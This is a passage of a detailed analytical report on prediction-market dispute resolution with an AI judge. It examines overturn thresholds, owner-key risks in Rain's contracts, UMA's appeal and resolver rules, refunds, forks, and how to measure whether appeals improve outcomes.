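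Suppose Lex makes 1,000 rulings and 50 are wrong. Losing parties appeal 60% of the wrong rulings and 10% of the right ones, which makes 30 appeals of wrong rulings and 95 of right ones. Lex is then wrong in 30 of the 125 appealed cases, or 24%. Gensyn's formula gives a threshold of 76% instead of 95%.

The price of an appeal affects this figure. If a cheap bond led people to appeal 40% of the correct rulings, there would be 380 such appeals, and only about 7% of the appealed rulings would be wrong. With an expensive bond, ε could exceed one half, and under the formula a minority could then overturn the AI, though a designer would presumably still require a simple majority.

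Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI rulings that people later appealed. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who gave five models disputed Polymarket markets. The best model agreed with UMA's final result in 89.6% of them and the weakest in 71.4%. If UMA was always right, the error rates are about 10% and 29%, which would give thresholds of 90% and 71%. But UMA's voters were probably wrong in some cases, and a model that answered those correctly would be counted as wrong here.

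Disputed markets also include many easy cases that would be less likely to reach an appeal. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early". A judge that can check a date should handle many of these well, leaving the parties little reason to appeal. More of the appeals would then concern questions of interpretation, such as whether buses count as traffic, so the 10% figure is probably too low for appealed rulings.

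### When honest voters make mistakes

Gensyn assumes that everyone except the attacker knows the truth and votes for it. If honest voters are sometimes wrong, a high threshold can prevent them from overturning the AI's errors even when there is no attacker.

In the earlier panel of nine independent voters, each right 80% of the time, a simple majority corrects a wrong ruling about 98% of the time. A 95% threshold requires all nine votes, because eight out of nine is only 89%. All nine voters are right 13% of the time, so most wrong rulings would stand. A larger panel makes correction even less likely. With 100 such voters, about 80 will usually be right, and the chance that at least 95 are right is roughly one in 50,000.

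A simple majority, by contrast, occasionally reverses a correct ruling. The table gives the share of appeals that end in a wrong outcome, counting both correct rulings that are reversed and incorrect rulings that are upheld.

| Votes needed to overturn | Lex wrong in 5% of appeals | 10% | 24% | 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
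| 7 of 9 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| 9 of 9 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 20.8% | 36.4% |

When the AI is wrong in 5% or 10% of appeals, it helps to require more than a simple majority to overturn it, but six of the nine votes are enough. Requiring all nine, as Gensyn's formula would, reduces the error rate only from 5% to 4.3%, which hardly justifies holding a vote.

The best rule in this example treats Lex as a voter with extra weight. If each person is right with probability *p*, the panel should overturn the ruling when the votes against it exceed the votes for it by more than

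ln((1 − ε)/ε) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For ε = 5% and *p* = 80%, this is about 2.1, so Lex's ruling is worth roughly two votes. A panel of nine should overturn it on a 6–3 vote but not on a 5–4 vote, and a panel of 100 should overturn it on a 52–48 vote. As the panel grows, the best threshold approaches one half, because many independent people's judgments outweigh one AI's.

This calculation leaves out attackers, just as Gensyn's leaves out honest mistakes. It also assumes that the voters don't copy Lex or each other. If voters already lean towards the published ruling because they expect others to support it, requiring a supermajority to overturn it adds to the advantage the AI already has.

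A high threshold also discourages good appeals. Ana's appeal pays only if the chance of a reversal is above 4.8%. If all nine voters must agree, she has to be at least 35% sure that Lex is wrong, compared with about 3% under a simple majority. The 95% threshold would therefore deter many weaker appeals, and Lex would be wrong in a larger share of those that remain. A designer who chose the threshold from the old error rate would then have set it too high.

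### Errors that an attacker can use

Gensyn refines the model for markets with several outcomes. Someone who has bet on one wrong answer gains nothing if the AI gives a different wrong answer. Let ε* be the largest probability that the AI's answer falls in any one set of wrong answers from which some attacker could profit. The vulnerability becomes max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), ε*α}, and the best threshold is

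α = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*).

An AI that is wrong 10% of the time in a market with five outcomes may spread its errors evenly over the four wrong answers. An attacker who has picked one of those answers in advance can then use only a quarter of the errors, so ε* is 2.5%. The best threshold rises from 90% to 97%, and the vulnerability falls from 0.09 to about 0.024.

This answers the objection that the basic model treats every error as an opportunity for the attacker. It doesn't help with the bridge, because a Yes/No market has only one wrong answer. It also doesn't help against someone who bets honestly, sees the AI rule wrongly in their favour, and then decides to defend the ruling. Gensyn points out that ε* equals ε in this case. A popular market will probably have holders of every outcome, so some of them will benefit from the AI's error. At a threshold of 97%, anyone with 3% of the vote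 could protect the error.

LLM errors are rarely spread evenly. Gensyn recommends auditing a model on past questions to find where its mistakes cluster, and suggests rewarding people who discover biases.

The same formula covers an attacker who has limited influence over the AI, for example through planted evidence. Suppose Lex is normally wrong 5% of the time, but an attacker could raise this to 40%. To plan for both possibilities, the designer should use 5% for ε and 40% for ε*, which gives a threshold of about 70% and a vulnerability of 0.28. Keeping the threshold at 95% would leave a vulnerability of 0.38. Even partial influence over the AI greatly weakens the case for a very high threshold.

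### Letting the threshold follow the AI's confidence

Gensyn's other refinement changes the threshold from case to case. The AI estimates its chance of being wrong, *s*, and the contract sets α at 1 − *s*. Based on the figures from the earlier test of three models, overturning a ruling would take 98% of the vote when the models agreed with high confidence, 75% when they agreed with lower confidence, and 58% when they split.

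This partly answers the objection about hard cases, since the AI should estimate a higher chance of error on a difficult question, making its ruling easier to overturn. But the estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that rulings with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong 5% of the time. Gensyn says that LLMs can provide such estimates.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a set margin. When the margin was one year, they reported 34% confidence on average, but their actual chance of being that close was 9.6%.

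An overconfident judge would set the threshold too high in the very cases people are likely to appeal. Newer judges may be less overconfident. On the same task, across all levels of difficulty, the five models with extended reasoning were 53.5% confident on average and had a 54.2% chance of being right, while the six without it were clearly overconfident. But guessing a lifespan from statistics is different from interpreting a market's rule, so a designer would have to test the judge on past disputes.

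Even perfect calibration wouldn't remove the selection problem. If Lex is wrong in exactly 5% of the rulings to which it assigns a 5% chance of error, the error rate among the appealed ones will still be higher. With the appeal rates from the earlier example, it would be 24%. The designer should therefore base the threshold on how often appealed rulings with a given confidence turned out to be wrong.

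Lex's confidence also has to be credibly neutral, or people will try to change it. If Ana expects to lose, she could submit conflicting evidence that doesn't persuade Lex but makes it less certain, which would lower the number of votes she needs on appeal.

A few fixed levels would be harder to exploit than a threshold that moves with every percentage point. For example, a contract could require two-thirds of the vote when the models agree and a simple majority when they split. Two-thirds matches the six votes out of nine that worked best for a fairly accurate AI, and protecting a wrong ruling would then take more than a third of the vote instead of a twentieth. The figures behind the two-thirds level are illustrative, though, and a system where one holder is known to have 40% of the vote might prefer a simple majority throughout.

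### Deciding the case afresh

The designer can also give the AI's ruling no formal weight and let the voters decide the original question. In a Yes/No market, this is the same as requiring a simple majority to overturn the AI, except when the vote is tied. It is the safer choice while nobody knows how often the AI's appealed rulings are wrong.

Voters who decide afresh still have to choose how much to trust the AI, and the fact that somebody appealed may be evidence that it was wrong. *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (Shavell, 1996) responds to the economist Edward Schwartz's criticism of the assumption that appeal judges ignore such evidence. In the earlier example, a voter who knows only that Lex is right 95% of the time will trust it too much if it is right in just 76% of appealed cases. But if voters treat every appeal as evidence of an error, people can win votes simply by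 appealing. Publishing the AI's record on appealed cases would at least give voters the right starting point.

UMA gives no weight to the first report, and its 65% threshold applies whichever outcome the voters support. Gensyn's article still describes UMA's rule as a simple majority. According to UMA, the votes must also represent at least five million tokens. A vote that falls short moves to the next 48-hour round. When the system launched, a question could be deleted after four votes had failed to decide it.

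Under this rule, someone with 40% of the staked tokens can block a decision but can't impose one. If Rain used a 65% threshold for overturning Lex, the same person could make a wrong ruling final. UMA's approach replaces some wrong payouts with delays, although traders may wait more than a week and still get no answer. Blocking also gets easier when turnout falls. If holders of 10% of the staked tokens don't vote, a decision needs 72% of the votes cast to reach 65% of the total, and someone with just over 25% of the total can block it.

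Liu and colleagues propose making attacks expensive instead of relying on the threshold alone. The vote settles the market immediately, but the winning voters' stakes stay locked for a time. During that time, anyone can post a bond to request a review by a trusted authority. The review doesn't reverse the payout, but the authority takes the stakes of those who voted wrongly and uses them to compensate the victims.

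An attack can't be profitable if the total committed stake is at least π/α, where π is the attacker's possible gain in dollars and α is the share of the stake needed to force a result. UMA's threshold is 65%, so a possible gain of $650,000 requires $1 million in stake. Liu and colleagues checked this condition for 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the money bet on each market as the possible gain. UMA's voters had too little stake in 24 of them. The actual deterrent is much weaker because UMA takes only 0.1% of a stake for a wrong vote.

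By the same reasoning, a very high overturn threshold lets an attacker protect a wrong ruling at less risk. At α = 95%, the attacker puts only about 5% of the stake at risk, so deterring a gain of $650,000 would require $13 million in stake, 13 times as much as under UMA's rule.

The proposal works only if somebody requests a review of every manipulated vote and the authority always recognises which votes were wrong. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets for this reason. If the rule doesn't settle whether buses count as traffic, there is no correct answer, so the authority can't decide whether to punish the people who voted for Ana or those who voted for Ben.

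## Limiting who can change the system, and planning for a tier that fails

Even a high overturn threshold doesn't protect traders from somebody who can replace the AI judge or the contract that counts the votes. Before buying shares, a trader would want to know who has that power, and what happens to their money if the AI or the voters never answer.

### What a single key controls in Rain

According to Hacken's audit, one address owns RainDeployer, the contract that creates Rain's markets and stores the protocol's settings. Only this owner can use the contract's more than twenty administrative functions, and every change takes effect at once, without a vote, a second signature or a waiting period. This is much more centralised than Rain's public descriptions suggest. Its page on Dune, a site for blockchain data, calls the protocol "fully decentralized", and the launch text on HackerNoon describes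 the RAIN token as supporting "DAO governance", which usually means that token holders vote on changes.

Two of these functions affect disputes directly. One replaces the account that acts as the AI judge, and the other replaces the oracle factory, which sets up the human panel on appeal. Suppose a thief steals the owner's key and bets on No in the bridge market. He could make his own account the judge, rule for No, and send Ana's appeal to a contract that always returns No. To an observer, this would look like an AI ruling that human voters had upheld.

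Rain could reduce the risk by making the owner a wallet that needs several signatures, because the contract checks only the owner's address. But the code doesn't require this, and Hacken describes the owner as a single private key. Rain's *Factory Pool Deployer Interface* confirms that only the owner can make the two replacements. It also calls the account that submits the AI's first report an "EOA" (externally owned account), an ordinary account operated with a private key. As for votes by token holders, Rain's architecture documentation lists governance among the token's functions, but only as "implied".

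### Which changes reach an open market

Nobody can change a market's code once the market exists, which is the best evidence for Rain's claim. Each market is a separate contract, and creating it permanently disables the function that could replace its parts. If the owner raises the fees or installs new trading code, the change applies only to later markets. The fees have no upper limit, but a creator can at least check them before opening a market.

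A market with fixed code still relies on contracts that can change. On appeal, it gets a panel through RainDeployer, which uses whichever factory the owner has chosen. Hacken warns that a wrong or malicious factory address would affect all later appeals. Ana could check the factory before buying her shares and still get a different one when she appeals.

It is less certain whether a new AI judge would also take over disputes in markets that are already open. Hacken describes the AI that makes first reports as a default for new markets, but does not limit the AI that rules on disputes to new markets. This suggests that open markets would use the replacement, though only the code could confirm it.

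The owner can also replace RainDeployer's code. Hacken discusses the danger to future markets, but an upgrade could also affect open markets, because they depend on RainDeployer for their panels. Only RainDeployer can call swapOracleFixedFee, a function that converts a market's entire token balance to USDT, a dollar-pegged token, and sends it to the platform or the recipient of the oracle fees. The function's name suggests that Rain meant it for collecting a fee, but an owner who upgraded RainDeployer might be able to call it on a market that holds traders' money. This is an inference from how the upgrade and the swap function fit together, not a reported attack, and the market's code may restrict when the function works.

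| What the owner can change | Effect on open markets | Effect on future markets |
|---|---|---|
| Factory for human panels | Yes, on the next appeal | Yes |
| AI judge for disputes | Probably | Yes |
| AI account for first reports | No | Yes |
| Fees | No | Yes |
| Code for trading, disputes and payouts | No | Yes |
| RainDeployer's own code | Yes, wherever a market relies on it | Yes |

An earlier audit by Hacken, from August 2025, describes the RAIN token as upgradeable, so the token's behaviour can change in markets that use it, even though the markets can't be changed.

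The human vote is final, but Hacken didn't review the contracts that count it. Hacken warns that payouts could go to the wrong people or stop permanently if those contracts reported the wrong winner or failed to respond.

### Cases that can get stuck

Hacken made 49 findings. Rain fixed 40, reduced the risk of one, and accepted the other eight, which means it left those problems in place. At least three of the accepted findings could keep traders from getting paid.

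If the AI never names a winner, no other account can do so in its place. The money therefore stays locked if the AI's operator loses the key or goes out of business. Changing the default AI account doesn't unlock it, because that setting applies only to new markets.

Ana and Ben could still get their $400 out by merging their shares, but only until somebody closes the market. A person who closes it in good faith, expecting Delphi to report, could therefore remove their only way to recover the money.

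Another accepted finding is that a failed currency trade can block an appeal. To pay for the human panel, the contract trades part of the market's fees for USDT on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. If the trade fails, perhaps because there is too little money to trade against, so does the appeal. According to Hacken, this can trap the market in the disputed state. Even if Lex's ruling later became final, Ana would have lost her chance to appeal. An outage of an hour or two could be enough, because she has at most that long to file.

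The third problem is that issuers of some dollar-pegged tokens can block an address from receiving them. The first claim in a Rain market also pays the creator and the person who referred them, so if either address is blocked, the payment can fail and lock everyone's money. Anyone can open a market, so a creator could cause this on purpose.

UMA's oracle avoids the same problem by recording a debt when a payment fails, so the case can move on and the recipient can collect later. Rain already has a fallback for the fees it exchanges for RAIN tokens, which it then destroys. If the exchange fails, the money goes to the platform. Rain could use a similar fallback for appeals and pay the voters in the market's own token. Fallbacks also need testing. Hacken found a high-severity bug, which Rain has fixed, in the code that handles failed exchanges of these fees. It could have drained money from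 the market's reserves.

### Two bugs in the price and the funding of a challenge

Two public bug reports on the contracts that Rain used before V2 apparently come from HackenProof's *Rain Smart Contract Audit Contest* (2025), which ended on 19 November. The contest excluded "centralization risks", so it offered no reward for reporting the owner's powers.

The first report is about the $1,000 cap on the bond. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units. A USDT token has one million units, while many other tokens have a billion billion (10¹⁸). Rain's code set the cap at one billion units, which is $1,000 in USDT but only a billionth of a token with 10¹⁸ units. The HackenProof report's test opened a dispute for that price, which means anyone could have delayed payouts almost for free. The report claims that the bug made disputes 10 billion times cheaper than intended, but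 its own numbers give a factor of a trillion for a token worth a dollar.

The question still matters in V2, because Rain's developer kit offers markets in both USDT and RAIN, and a RAIN token is divisible into 10¹⁸ units. V2 calculates the bond from exchange quotes, which suggests that Rain replaced the old formula but doesn't prove that the new cap is right.

The second report, HackenProof's *Oracle creation DoS via unsafe approve pattern (USDT-style tokens require zero-first)*, describes one way appeals could fail. RainDeployer has to authorise the factory to take the voters' reward. Some tokens don't allow a new authorisation while part of an old one remains unspent. All markets share RainDeployer, so an authorisation left partly unspent after one appeal could block later appeals in other markets that use the same token.

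The test reproduced the fault using an imitation of USDT and a dummy factory that never collected its money. If the real factory always collects the full amount, nothing is left over and the next appeal works. The report therefore shows that the code was fragile, but it doesn't show that anyone in a live market lost an appeal.

HackenProof rated the first bug high and the second medium, but it hides the current status of both reports, so outsiders can't confirm that Rain fixed either. The rewards were $1 and $64. The contest paid $9,999 in total and received 672 submissions, so the small sums may reflect how many people shared the money more than how serious the bugs were.

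The owner could repair the second fault in minutes by installing a new factory, which would start without the old authorisation. The same power that lets the owner interfere with open markets can therefore be used to rescue them. If Rain simply removed that power, a bug in the appeal process could become permanent.

### What UMA gained by restricting access

UMA has become somewhat less open, starting with the list of approved reporters it announced for Polymarket in August 2025. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), an address qualified if it had made at least 20 reports in the previous three months and more than 95% of them were correct.

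The 37 addresses that met this standard had made 96% of all reports, and 99.7% of their reports were accurate. Everyone else's were 85.8% accurate. Out of 10,000 reports, the approved group would make 9,600 and get about 29 wrong, while the others would make 400 and get about 57 wrong. If the approved group made all 10,000, there would be about 30 errors instead of 86, a drop of 65%.

That estimate is probably a little too favourable, because UMA measured these addresses' accuracy over the same three months it used to choose them. But it is close to the 59% drop UMA later measured. The list also protects newcomers. UMA says some people encouraged inexperienced users to submit wrong answers, then disputed those answers to collect the reward.

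Under this restriction, a person who knows the answer may have to wait for an approved reporter to submit it. Newcomers also can't build a record in markets that accept only approved reporters. UMA still runs an open version of its oracle alongside the restricted one, according to Polymarket Guide's *Oracle Interface*, so newcomers may be able to build a record there. Anyone can still dispute a reported answer.

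The reporter contract that UMA built for the newest Polymarket markets restricts a more important step, settling a report. OpenZeppelin explains that a report doesn't become final when the challenge window closes. Only an account with the "resolver" role can settle it, so the report stays unsettled if the resolver doesn't act.

This gives UMA a last check on reports that nobody challenged. For example, UMA's governance could withdraw support for a type of question while a report on it is pending, which would make disputes impossible. An automatic system would then finalise even a false report, but the resolver can hold it back. The contract also lets UMA filter out badly formed questions before it commits money to them.

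In exchange, traders depend on an operator to get paid. OpenZeppelin noted that honest challengers may also have to wait for the resolver to release their bonds, and suggested letting anyone settle a case after a long grace period. UMA declined because this would change which parties the system relies on. The resolver can't invent an outcome, but an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can impose one directly.

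That override can be useful. OpenZeppelin found that if UMA raised the minimum challenge window, markets registered under the old setting could get stuck, and only Polymarket's override could have resolved them. UMA has since fixed the problem. But OpenZeppelin assumed in its audit that everyone with special access would act honestly and competently, so the audit can't reassure a trader who doubts that they will.

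### Delays and additional keys

The simplest protection against a sudden change is to make the owner wait. If Rain's owner had to announce a new judge or factory seven days in advance, a dispute that had already begun would normally finish under the old arrangement, since the human vote takes about three days. Traders in other markets would have a week to leave. Ana might have to sell her Yes shares at a discount if other traders are worried too. As long as the market is open, she can instead buy 400 No shares and merge them with her Yes shares for $400.

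The drawback is that repairs have to wait as well. If the authorisation fault blocked appeals for a week, many wrong AI rulings would become final. An emergency pause could stop the challenge windows from running out until the repair takes effect. It should not be able to change an outcome, and it should expire after a set period, because whoever controls it can delay everyone's winnings. UMA's new contract has a narrower pause, which works only before anyone has reported an answer.

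Requiring several keys protects against theft. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. With a single key, the system has a 2% chance of being taken over. If any change needs three out of five keys, and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to about one in 13,000. The same rule protects against loss, since the remaining holders can still make changes if one or two keys are lost.

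Those numbers are too optimistic if five employees of the same company keep their keys in the same way. The holders can also agree to cheat, and finding three of them in an emergency takes time. Extra keys therefore work best with a delay, which gives traders a chance to react to a change that all the holders support.

A system can also divide powers among separate roles, so that a thief with one key doesn't control everything. UMA's oracle has different roles for upgrading the code, changing general settings and adjusting individual questions. Its reporter contract also limits how many times an operator can manually reopen a question, which reduces the damage a stolen key can do. Separate roles make the system harder to understand and create more accounts to protect.

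### A default when a tier is silent

Every step needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed. If Lex doesn't decide the case within, say, 12 hours, it could go straight to the human oracles. Ana and Ben would get a decision without depending on the AI's operator, but somebody would have to pay the voters for a case that nobody had appealed.

It is harder to choose a default for when the voters don't respond. Truemarkets replaces attesters who don't respond, which is a sensible first step, but each replacement takes time. If the new voters don't respond either, the contract could let the AI's ruling stand. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 76% of appealed cases, which is still better than chance.

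But a default gives one side a reason to prevent the vote. If Lex has ruled for No and the appeal needs at least five of nine votes to count, Ben can keep that ruling by persuading five people not to vote. They might find that easier to justify than voting for an answer they think is wrong. A penalty for not voting discourages this, and a generous deadline keeps a short outage from deciding the case.

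### Refunds

If every tier fails, the contract can return the money. Pitchmkt, a contest platform, refunds all participants automatically if its administrators don't publish the results in time. Refunds work well when everybody has paid an entry fee into one pool, but they are more complicated in a prediction market, where people buy shares from each other at changing prices.

Suppose Ana sells her 400 Yes shares to Carla for 90 cents each before the market fails. Carla has paid $360 and Ben $160, but the contract holds only the original $400, so it can't refund the full $520. If it pays 50 cents a share instead, Carla and Ben get $200 each, so Carla loses $160 and Ben gains $40.

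Equal refunds also reward sabotage. When Yes is almost certain to win, Ben's shares are nearly worthless, but a refund would give him $200, so he would have a reason to keep the resolver offline or block the payout. Paying each side according to the market price would reduce this incentive. With Yes at 95 cents and No at 5 cents, Ben would receive only $20. Traders could manipulate the final price, so the contract should use an average over several days.

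Markets in Rain V2 can call a refund function in the contracts that run the human vote. Hacken warns that a failure of this function could block a market permanently, so a refund meant for when the human-vote tier fails shouldn't depend on that tier's contracts.

Refunds also help when no tier has failed but no answer fits. OpenZeppelin (2025) found that traders on another prediction market couldn't claim anything if a contest ended in a tie or the event never took place. A designer can prevent this by including a refund or an even split among the possible outcomes from the start.

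### Splitting the system as a last resort

None of these safeguards helps if dishonest people control most of the votes. Augur, an early prediction market, has a last resort for this case, called a fork. If a dispute escalates far enough, the system splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Holders of its token, REP, choose which version to move their tokens to, and can't move them back.

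Suppose all the tokens are worth $10 million and an attacker owns 60% of them, enough to win any ordinary vote. After a fork, the other holders move to the truthful version. If traders follow them, few people will want tokens from the attacker's version, and his $6 million stake could become almost worthless. The attack makes sense only if he can win more than $6 million from the markets.

But a fork can't copy the money traders have deposited. If a market holds $400 in USDT, the two versions can't both pay it out, so the system needs a rule for which version receives it. If the money follows the majority of tokens, the attacker still gets it, and the only deterrent is the value his tokens lose.

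A fork is also very disruptive, because every token holder has to choose a version, trading sites have to decide which one to support, and other markets may have to wait. It is meant for cases where someone is clearly trying to force a false outcome. If honest people disagreed about whether buses count as traffic, a fork would split the system without settling the question. It would also do little for Rain unless the human oracles held a token that lost its value when they ruled dishonestly.

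## Measuring whether appeals improve the outcomes

Human voters can reverse correct rulings as well as wrong ones, so an appeal may leave traders with worse outcomes than the AI alone would have, even if nobody has captured the vote or stolen a key. To find out whether appeals help, an operator has to count wrong outcomes and trace where each one arose.

### Three routes to a wrong outcome

Once the AI has ruled, a market can end wrongly in three ways: nobody appeals a wrong ruling, the voters uphold a wrong ruling, or they overturn a correct one. Let ε be the AI's error rate, *a* the share of its wrong rulings that somebody appeals, and *b* the share of its correct rulings that somebody appeals. Let *u* be the chance that the voters uphold a wrong ruling and *v* the chance that they overturn a correct one. The share of wrong outcomes is then

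ε(1 − *a*) + ε*au* + (1 − ε)*bv*.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of its rulings, and losing parties appeal 80% of the wrong rulings and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 rulings, 500 are wrong. The voters see 400 of those, along with 475 correct rulings. The table compares three panels that might hear these 875 appeals.

| Panel | Wrong, never appealed | Wrong, upheld | Correct, overturned | All wrong outcomes | Appeals that succeed |
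|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in 10% of appeals | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 50% |
| Always upholds the AI | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

With the first panel, the appeal cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.9%, and more than half of the remaining errors are rulings that nobody appealed. Even perfect voters couldn't get the rate below 1%, so the operator should work on sending them more of the wrong rulings, for example by lowering the bond or referring cases automatically.

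The coin-tossing panel makes outcomes slightly worse than having no appeal at all. Its largest source of error is overturning correct rulings. With this panel, the operator needs better voters or fewer appeals of correct rulings. If people appealed 10% of the correct rulings instead of 5%, the total error rate would rise to 7.8% with the coin-tossing panel but only to 2.4% with the good panel.

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) argues that jurors who gain nothing by studying the evidence have no reason to do better than a coin flip. In this example, the AI is wrong in 400 of the 875 appealed cases, so the appeal helps only if the voters err in fewer than 46% of those cases.

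The formula leaves out a fourth route to a wrong outcome on Rain. Lex rules only on disputed markets, so a false first report that nobody disputes never reaches it. Suppose traders dispute 200 out of 10,000 markets, and 1% of the undisputed reports are wrong. The disputed markets would end with about four wrong outcomes and the undisputed ones with 98, so an operator who studied only disputes would miss nearly all the errors.

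### Why appeal and reversal rates mislead

Operators can easily count how many rulings people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed, but neither number measures accuracy. In the table, the good panel reverses 47% of appealed rulings and the coin reverses 50%, although the coin leaves almost three times as many wrong outcomes. A reversal rate near zero is also ambiguous, because the AI may be right in nearly every appealed case or the voters may approve whatever it decides.

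The appeal rate also doesn't show how many wrong rulings went unappealed. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 rulings and hear 200 appeals, 80 of them against wrong rulings. In the first, the AI made 100 errors, so 20 went unappealed. In the second, it made 500, but the bond was so expensive that 420 went unappealed. If the voters are equally accurate, both systems will report the same appeal and reversal rates.

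Later sources can misreport a low dispute rate as high accuracy. When UMA introduced its Optimistic Truth Bot, it compared the bot's 78% accuracy with a human "benchmark" of 98.2%, which is the share of reports that nobody disputed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* then gives 98.2% as the overall accuracy of human answers and concludes that LLMs make significantly more errors. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the human figure counts a wrong report as a success if nobody disputes it and a correct report as a failure if somebody does.

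Published dispute rates count different things. UMA says people dispute 2% of answers, and Kota puts the figure at about 1.5%. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed markets among 140,582 on Polymarket, or 0.4%. Polymarket's own figure of 0.2% covers only contracts that trigger a vote. Raw totals depend partly on how much people trade. Mint reported that traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets in 2026 by May, more than in all of 2025. But trading had also grown very quickly, so we can't tell from the total whether reports had become less reliable.

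The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge. Disputes fell by 68% after UMA let Polymarket restrict who could report outcomes. The voters were the same people as before, so an operator who graded them by the number of disputes would have credited them with an improvement that came from restricting the reporters.

Ordinary courts face the same difficulty. The Unified Patent Court hears patent cases for a group of European countries. Wolters Kluwer's *UPC Appeal Rates and Case Distribution* argues against using the court's appeal statistics to grade its judges, partly because a reversal can clarify the law for everyone. It proposes separating the statistics by factors including the type of decision, the division that made it and the stage the case had reached.

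UMA's votes show why the type of decision matters. Liu and colleagues counted 54% of results as "too early". Each of these rejects the disputed report, so the reversal rate is at least 54%. Most reversals happened because someone reported an answer too soon, so the rate is very little evidence of how well anyone handles a question like whether buses are traffic.

### Five models against UMA's results

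The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing AI judges on real disputes. It covers the 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had reached a final resolution by 27 October 2025, when the researchers downloaded the platform's records. They ran each model three times and counted the majority result as its answer.

In the second experiment, four of the models tried to predict disputes from a market's rule and dates. The prompt included nine examples of disputed markets and three of undisputed ones.

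| Model | Agreed with the final result (259 markets) | Correctly sorted disputed from undisputed (1,098 markets) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | Not tested |

The top three models are only four markets apart, so their order means little. With 259 markets, DeepSeek's result is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 85% and 93%. More surprisingly, the version of GPT-4o built for web search did worse than the ordinary one, and Wen and colleagues don't explain why.

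The test may have made agreement too easy. The prompt told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but their searches could still return later articles, including ones that reported the outcome. The other 299 disputed markets had no final resolution in the data, and some of them may have been the hardest.

Some of the 259 results may not come from a vote. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical sequence. Polymarket holds a binding vote only after a second challenge, so a market with one dispute may have ended with a second proposal that nobody contested. Matching an uncontested proposal is probably much easier than matching the result of a contested vote.

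### What agreement with UMA leaves out

Matching UMA's votes perfectly wouldn't prove that a model was accurate. Liu and colleagues point out that the winning vote in such a system defines the official outcome, with no independent check, although UMA claims that its voters "always converge on the truth". In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. When those voters cause a market to resolve incorrectly, a model that gives the right answer counts as wrong.

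DeepSeek disagreed with the final result in 27 of the 259 markets. Suppose UMA was wrong in 13 markets, or about 5%. If all 13 are among the disagreements, DeepSeek was right in those 13 and wrong in the other 14, an error rate of 5%. If all 13 are among the agreements, DeepSeek made the same 13 mistakes plus 27 of its own, an error rate of 15%. Agreement is 90% in both cases, but a designer would set a very different overturn threshold for each.

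In some of the 27 disagreements, the model surely made an error, such as missing an article or confusing a date. In others, UMA may have been wrong. If the Ukraine minerals market is in the sample, a model that correctly answered No would have been marked wrong. Some markets may have no correct answer because the rule is ambiguous, as in the market on Zelensky's suit. In others, the model and the voters may have answered different questions. UMA now shows its voters Polymarket's later clarifications, and a model that received only the original rule would have missed them.

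Nobody has published a breakdown of these cases, although an expert could review the 27 disagreements in about six hours, at 13 minutes each. Reviewing all 259 markets would take 56 hours and cost about $1,700 at the wage assumed earlier, but it would also catch the errors that UMA and the model share.

Running an AI alongside human reporters, as UMA does with its bot, is a safe way to collect evidence before giving the AI any power, but the evidence is limited. According to UMA, the bot starts only after a person has reported an outcome, so it mostly gets questions that are ready to answer. Its overseer also checks answers against the market price, so the bot's agreement with the final outcome is partly agreement with the traders.

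### Why the audit has to be random

The second experiment suggests that current methods can't predict from the rule alone which markets will be disputed, so an operator couldn't rely on them to choose which markets to review. Claude, the best of the four models, flagged 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones. Half of the markets in the sample were disputed, compared with only 0.4% on Polymarket. At the same rates, Claude would flag about 28,000 of the 140,582 markets, including fewer than 200 disputed ones.

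GPT-4o's result slightly weakens the conclusion that disputes have little to do with a rule's wording. It was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance, and its answers reversed would have been more accurate than Claude's. Something in the rules or dates therefore differs between the two groups, although it may only be the kind of market.

The operator should therefore draw cases at random, including from markets that nobody disputed or appealed. Experts would decide each case without knowing the AI's ruling, the vote, the market price or whether anyone had appealed. They shouldn't hold shares in the market, and they need a third option for cases where the rules don't settle the question. They should also record whether the decisive evidence was available at the time. If the city had posted its notice about the Calder Street bridge a week late, Lex would have made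 an error that even a better judge couldn't have avoided.

A simple random sample of 300 rulings from the earlier example would contain only about 26 appealed rulings. It is better to draw 300 appealed and 300 unappealed rulings separately, then weight the two error rates by each group's share of the total.

Experts can measure directly whether appeals help by comparing their own answer in each appealed case with the AI's ruling and the final vote. With the panel that errs 10% of the time, they should find that voters corrected about 123 wrong rulings and overturned about 16 correct ones. If a coin flip decided each appeal instead, it would correct about 69 wrong rulings and overturn about 81 correct ones.

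The error rate among unappealed cases is harder to estimate because errors are rare, at about 1.1% of cases in the example. If the experts find three errors in 300 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Estimating it to within half a percentage point would take about 1,700 cases.

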